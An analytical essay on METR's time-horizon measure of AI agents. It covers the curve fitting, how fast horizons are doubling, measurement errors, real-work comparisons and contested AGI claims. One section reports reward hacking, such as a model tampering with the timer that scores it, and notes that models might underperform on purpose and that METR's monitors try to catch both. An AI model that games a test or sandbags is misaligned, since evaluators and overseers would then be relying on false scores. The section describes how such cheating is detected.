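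Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, using a harness that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, even on tasks with a continuous score, where the model has to reach a mark set by human performance. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a large group of similar ones. It then fits this curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

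Here $t$ is the task's length in human time. Fitting the formula estimates $h$, the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$, which controls how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The formula is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of $t$.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work on its own. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR wants long tasks in which later work depends on earlier work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new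 problem.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR times professionals who have no prior familiarity with the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested some issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task at the limit of an eight-hour horizon might take someone who knew the code between half an hour and an hour and a half.

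### One scale for tasks and models

METR's method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse many tests. In that theory, a question's difficulty and a person's ability are numbers on the same scale, and someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. Psychologists usually estimate difficulty from the answers themselves, whereas METR measures it by how long people take to complete the task.

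Measuring tasks in human working time gives the scale a meaningful unit. A two-hour task is easier to understand than a model ability of 1.3. The drawback is that tasks that take people longer may not be harder for models. On METR's suite they generally are, and the logarithm of human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

Tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects how many of the tasks the model can do, rather than an even chance of success on each one.

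Difficulty for models rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalyses METR's results for 26 models, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling represents more progress at some horizon lengths than at others.

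*BRIDGE* (2026) reverses METR's procedure. It estimates task difficulty from models' results, as in item response theory, and then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This could estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed, which would be useful because paying several experts to each spend a month on the same task is expensive. For tasks that long, though, the conversion would have to hold well beyond the lengths used to calibrate it.

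### Two predictions for a 40-hour task

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at 1.6 hours and even at 8 hours, so making the task five times longer divides the odds by four. On METR's curve, this is true for any starting length, so at 40 hours the odds are 1 to 4, and the model should succeed 20% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

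$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

Forty hours is five half-lives, so the predicted success rate is 1/32, or about 3%. The same reasoning explains why a model that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

| Length of task for a person | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
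| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 3% |
| 80 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

We would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruined it, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve. His curve requires estimating only one number instead of two.

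On the available evidence, though, METR's curve fits better. Under Ord's rule, the 80% horizon must be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than a single half-life allows. In a March 2026 research note, METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. A Weibull curve, a more flexible version of Ord's, did about as well as METR's usual curve. The comparison didn't include Ord's one-number version.

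Ord may still be right about why models fail. He points out that if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the average success rate will fall more slowly with task length than a single half-life predicts. GPT-5's results suggest that tasks do differ. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, all six attempts came out the same, which would have happened on only about 3% of them if every attempt had been a coin flip. Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve. So 20% is the better guess for the chance of success on a 40-hour task picked at random from a suite like METR's, though the chance on a particular task may be higher or lower.

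People's success rates also decline more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. By Ord's rule, they should have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on over 20%. One explanation is that people are better than models at noticing and fixing their mistakes. Another, which Ord also mentions, is that the data combine stronger and weaker people, which would have the same effect as combining easier and harder tasks.

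The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For the model in the example, the 99% horizon is seven minutes under Ord's rule and just over two minutes under METR's curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, models would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks around the middle of 2029. Growth since 2024 looked faster, and at that rate models could get there in 2027 or late 2026.

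In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the old suite. On the new suite, time horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old one. Part of this change came from the choice of tasks, because the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. For example, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

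| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and its horizon was already half that. Cotra reports that, of the 19 tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

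The new suite was therefore running out of hard tasks within weeks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called it "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the next suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and some that require judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent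 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These figures agree fairly well with the earlier ones. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours by September, when Astra took the ARC-AGI-3 test. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would become a one-month horizon by about April 2027, two years before the central date in the original paper. That would be a month of software work, though, which Kwa and colleagues note is not the same as Ngo's one-month AGI.

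### Why saturation widens the intervals

METR estimates the uncertainty by recalculating each horizon thousands of times, each time with a random selection of the tasks and attempts. If a model fails plenty of long tasks, the estimated horizon doesn't change much. If it solves nearly everything, the point at which its success rate drops to 50% lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and the estimate depends heavily on a few of them. None of the tasks in the January suite took more than 30 hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

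*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example with a different set of tasks, which the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Astra had done almost perfectly on many of the shorter tests, and there were few long ones to show where it would start to fail. Adding ten imaginary tests lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, although Astra's actual results had not changed.

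A milder case appeared in the first paper, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

### Modelling choices

METR's curve has one slope for both short and long tasks, so failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

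Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR also found a mistake in its own calculation that had made the curves slightly too shallow. It corrected the mistake in March 2026, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The first five rows of the table above predate this correction.

The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about 15% are public and could have ended up in a model's training data. Without those, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7. The drop looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning problems that reward repeated small improvements, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR thinks the case mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change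 the estimate.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had measured times. Faisal reports that most times in the November suite are estimates.

When length estimates are this noisy, METR will tend to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers in a quiz were probably a bit lucky. This inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's attempt to correct for it lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

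METR's treatment of failures has the opposite effect. Suppose ten people attempt a task, three finish in about two hours, and the other seven give up after a whole day. METR would record a two-hour task, though a typical professional would need much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took people's failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

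The doubling time is much more robust and never changed by more than 10% in ErnestScribbler's analyses. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy ones. The harder tasks would then look too short, and growth would be faster than METR estimates.

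### Models that break the rules

A model can also be scored as successful without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that measures the speed. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score. For the January suite, METR also rewrote or removed some tasks, partly because they were too easy to cheat on.

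Reviewers can miss some cheating, which makes a horizon too long, and they must judge what counts as cheating when the instructions are vague. Treating every suspicious attempt as a failure may also be wrong, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. A few such decisions would hardly affect GPT-4's horizon, but for a model near the top of the suite, so few long tasks are informative that the same decisions could move the horizon by hours. Models could also underperform on purpose, which would make a horizon too short, and METR has been improving its automated monitors to catch this as well. The published intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts after reviewers have settled the scores, so they don't account for mistakes in those decisions.

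## Whether a long time horizon is evidence of general capability

If the recent trend continues, the best models will have a one-month time horizon on software tasks by spring 2027. That makes a month of human work an obvious candidate for the next threshold, but passing it would matter for AGI only if finishing long software tasks is good evidence of broader ability.

### The case for a one-month threshold

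Long tasks require abilities that short ones often don't. Someone who spends a month building an online shop has to decide what to do first, learn how the payment system works, and notice in the third week that a choice made in the first week was a mistake. No single hour of the work needs to be very hard. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

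Long projects require more than skill at short steps, because errors add up. Suppose a month's work consists of 167 one-hour steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. A model would have to get each step right 99.6% of the time to have a 50% chance of finishing. A model that finishes such projects is therefore either that accurate or, more plausibly, able to find and repair its own mistakes. Either ability is much closer to what we mean by competence than the ability to answer a sixty-item reasoning test.

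Human working time also puts very different tasks on one scale. It's hard to compare 60% on a puzzle test with 70% on a law exam, but a week of legal work and a week of programming are roughly comparable. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons have this problem too.

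### Length in forecasts and company goals

Kwa and colleagues ended their original extrapolation at a one-month horizon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, extends METR's trend to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers and then estimates how much faster AI research would go. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

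Other forecasters use horizons to check whether progress is on schedule. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

OpenAI has used task length as part of a goal. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition of the intern is sensibly modest because it specifies what kind of task the system can do and who is in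 charge, whereas, according to Transformer, people who post METR's chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person who can finish a month-long software project can probably also plan a trip, follow a film and use an unfamiliar website, but we can't assume the same of a model.

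METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine other benchmarks, using recorded human times where available and estimates elsewhere. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly an hour or more in programming, competition mathematics and science questions, but only about two minutes in operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people succeeded about 73% of the time on one such test, OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

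Horizons doubled every two to six months in most of these areas, though Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly. This growth is the best reply to the objection that METR measures only software tasks. If every horizon is growing exponentially, the areas that are behind will eventually reach a one-month horizon too. Computer use has improved a great deal since then, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

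But the reply relies on tests that computers can score. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these areas in training because a program can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. Progress may well be slower where programs can't check the answers.

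Some of the comparisons are also strange. An hour of driving consists mostly of repeating similar actions, so it isn't a one-hour task in the same sense as an hour of debugging. A car that drives for ten hours without an accident is more reliable than one that manages only one hour, but it hasn't necessarily planned any further ahead.

Even within software, training on narrow tasks could lengthen a model's horizon without making the model more general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the first suite took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the 2025 models. Most of the longer ones were cybersecurity contests, and METR had published descriptions of them. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training the model on similar contests. This would be harder with month-long projects, which involve many more decisions,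 but a suite with only a few of them would have the same weakness.

### Clean tasks and automatic scoring

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. In ordinary work, by contrast, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one task is usually connected to others, goals often change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished product is any good.

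Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness matters by giving each task one point for each of 16 features common in real work, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the model is working, and the need to find information that the instructions don't mention. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about eight percentage points for each extra feature. However, they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it.

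Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly clean. The average task had about three of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. The similar trends in the two halves are encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate, but they don't show whether the trend holds for the messiest tasks.

How a task is scored can matter even more. In follow-up work, METR found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but a reviewer judged none of it ready to use. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few tests and code that would be hard to maintain. Fixing an attempt that had passed would have taken a person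 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed to do such a task from scratch.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and professionals' first drafts often need changes too. METR addressed the second point in March 2026, when it asked maintainers to review a much larger set of AI-written fixes that had passed their automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written fixes. So a model that passed the tests had often solved the central problem without finishing the job. Such fixes still save a lot of work, but they shouldn't count as successes when the question is whether a machine can replace the person doing the job.

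### Length and difficulty

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objected to METR's chart soon after it appeared. They argued that an AI system can do some tasks of almost any length easily and can't do others of the same length, so no single length describes what the system can do.

The time a task takes people doesn't always match how hard it is for a model. A model can pick out a fact from a text that would take most people days to read. But in Humanity's First Exam, models that could do hours of programming miscounted coffee mugs that a person could count in a few seconds. Projects that take people equally long can also differ in how much feedback they give a model. Suppose a team would need six months to rewrite a program in a new language, and the old program comes with thousands of automatic tests. A model doing the rewrite can make a change, see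 which tests fail and try again. A six-month project to find out why customers are leaving provides no such feedback.

On METR's own suite, the time a task takes humans predicts well how models do on it, so Marcus and Davis are wrong if they mean that the chart measures nothing. But they are right that a time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks and doesn't carry over to tasks of another kind.

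The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR found that contractors took longer than the people who maintained its software. At the ratio it found, a month of work for a newcomer would take an insider about one to four working days.

The ratio is probably smaller for long projects. A newcomer might need a few days to understand a program, which matters much more for a one-hour repair than for a month's work, because by the second week the newcomer is partly an insider. This is a good reason to prefer a one-month threshold to a one-day threshold. A month-long project also requires a model to learn on the job to keep up, which is one of the abilities the threshold is supposed to test.

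### Half the time

A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in the suite. Few people would describe an accountant who got half of the company's annual accounts wrong as competent. On METR's curve, the length of task a model can handle falls quickly as the required reliability rises. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, the figures for a one-month model would be:

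| Required success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month (167 hours) |
| 80% | 33 hours |
| 95% | 5.5 hours |
| 99% | 48 minutes |

The last two rows assume that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, which METR hasn't shown.

METR defends the 50% figure by arguing that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, so the choice hardly affects the trend. A 50% chance of success can also be very useful when results are easy to check, because five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But attempts are often far from independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and trying again wouldn't have helped with those.

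People don't always succeed either, so the fairest standard would be the success rate of professionals on the same tasks, but this is difficult to establish. METR's contractors had a horizon of about an hour and a half by the same measure, and o3 had passed them by April 2025, though hardly anyone thinks it was a better engineer than they were. Some of the contractors probably lacked the right specialist knowledge, or gave up on a task they would have finished if their job had depended on it. A one-month threshold would need a better human baseline, from people with the relevant skills and a strong reason to finish.

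### Does it carry over to real work?

METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

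Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at the time, so one might have expected it to help with tasks that took around two hours. Much of the result probably comes from the programmers' knowledge of their own projects, which let them quickly do work that would take a contractor most of a day, and from their high standards, which no automatic test covered. The trial also measured how much AI helps a person, which can differ from what it achieves alone. Someone who keeps correcting a model's work may lose more time than they save.

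METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. This time, programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. The intervals for both estimates included zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR decided it would have to redesign the experiment.

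The original slowdown is therefore not a good guide to current models, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports and about assuming that a one-hour horizon makes a model useful for an hour of an expert's work.

### OpenAI's own tasks

Better recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which estimated how often its coding agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

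Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's suite gives about a working week, nearly twenty times as long. Context alone might explain most of this gap, which would make it weaker evidence against time horizons than it looks. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, they should be several times shorter than METR's contractors' times for the same work. Messier tasks would then explain much of the rest.

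In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same data and similar data from Google. METR hadn't measured these models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

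The gap is clearly large, but the 80% figures probably exaggerate it. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work, or leave out information the agent needs. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it will only do that on very short tasks. METR removes impossible tasks from its suite when it finds them. OpenAI's success rates also rose a lot in seven months, which is hard to call slow progress.

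A gap this large matters less for a forecast than for a threshold. If horizons on real work are a twentieth as long as on METR's suite but double just as fast, they will reach any given length just over four doublings later, which is roughly 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling. That delay may be tolerable in a forecast. But if AI reached a one-month horizon on METR's suite and someone announced that it could now do a month of real work, they would be badly wrong, because its horizon on real work would be about one working day.

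### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

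The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

The 65% score is the share of grading criteria the models met, not the share of tasks they finished. A research plan might meet most of the criteria and still be useless because it addresses the wrong question. The test covers one small organisation whose staff wrote the tasks, so it is weak evidence about other offices. Still, Astra, one of the models with a time horizon of about a week, couldn't reliably do routine work for people who know its strengths very well.

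METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up that company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But if the finding is even roughly right, models that fall short of an employee can still have a large effect on research. Such an effect needs only a few very strong abilities, so it doesn't show that the models are general.

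### Tasks that need judgment

Much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth doing, and a program can't easily score those decisions. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on the research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

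METR included more tasks of this kind in its November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's summary is therefore too negative about test design. Newsroom America's two statements can both be true, since a design may meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run. METR's ratings also show a large improvement in a year, which the headlines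 about failure leave out.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has accepted a professorship at Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, though he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Part of the difficulty is that people have to grade the models' judgments, and they are less likely to agree on those than on whether a program runs. Two philosophers may well disagree about how good an argument is, and a model that disagrees with both isn't necessarily wrong.

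### What a better test of length would require

METR doesn't treat its horizons as a threshold for general intelligence. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks are mostly software, require little context and are much cleaner than ordinary work. For the same reasons, a one-month horizon on METR's suite can't be a sufficient test for AGI as usually defined, though it would be strong evidence that a model can plan, correct itself and keep track of a large software project.

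Ngo's original definition is much closer to a measure of general capability, because it covers most cognitive tasks and compares the system with experts who have the same amount of time. Testing a system against it would take month-long projects from many professions, human reviewers, and experts who had worked on the same projects. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three people on each of 300 tasks would then cost at least $7.2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding 900 experts willing to leave their jobs for a month would be harder, and agreeing on which of them had done well would be harder still.

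## What happened when models passed the human score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize reported that the model could beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether they agreed, but ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

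A model had passed a human score that the test's designers had measured beforehand, so anyone who considered that score a threshold for AGI could have said so. Brockman and Huang didn't, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

### Two announcements without a test

Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but AGI Society found that he hadn't specified one. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, supports the Society. In it, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the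 next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". An opinion poll could check that prediction, though Turing proposed his game partly to avoid using a poll to decide whether machines can think.

Huang gave no definition either, and he had made the claim before. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported it in March, more than five months before Astra came out. Huang also had a commercial interest in making the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and his post credited Nvidia's chips and promised that 400,000 more were coming. As The Next Web points out, none of this makes the claim false. But it is a good reason to want a threshold set by someone else.

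Several researchers disagreed with the announcements. Shane Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told *Information Age* he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was probably right, because a later version of Astra still got some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong, although adults got some of them wrong too.

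### Astra and the tests proposed since Turing

A week after the launch, the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. It found that no test for AGI was generally accepted and that the results were very mixed. The table sorts some of the tests by the evidence available in September.

| Evidence about Astra | Tests |
|---|---|
| Only results from earlier GPT models | Imitation game, Lovelace Test |
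| Better than the human baseline | ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features |
| Partial success | OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), Agents' Last Exam (59.3%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2%), AutomationBench (41.4%) |
| Not covered by these results | Coffee Test, Robot Student Test, Nilsson's employment test |

To pass the Lovelace Test, a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed it in 2001 to rule out programs whose apparent creativity came from the programmer. The test no longer does this well, because the designers of a language model can rarely trace in detail how it produced a given sentence. Even mediocre writing might therefore pass.

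The last row contains some of the most demanding tests. The Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Another test requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Astra's listed results all come from work at a computer. The closest thing to an employment test is Epoch AI's trial using the organisation's own routine tasks, in which Astra met about two-thirds of the grading criteria.

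"Partial success" is also a loose description, because most of these benchmarks have no agreed pass mark. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is close to people's success rate on the original OSWorld. But people needed about two minutes for a typical task on the original, while OpenAI reports that Astra spent roughly 40 minutes on each task in the new version. The similar percentages therefore don't show whether Astra uses a computer as well as a person does.

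The Society also warned against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Only this later work is evidence about Astra, although the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build.

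The results are mixed, so whether Astra counts as an AGI depends on which tests one picks. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 and its 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath support calling it one, while AutomationBench and the coffee test are evidence against.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

One item on the Society's list does have a stated pass mark. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

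| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
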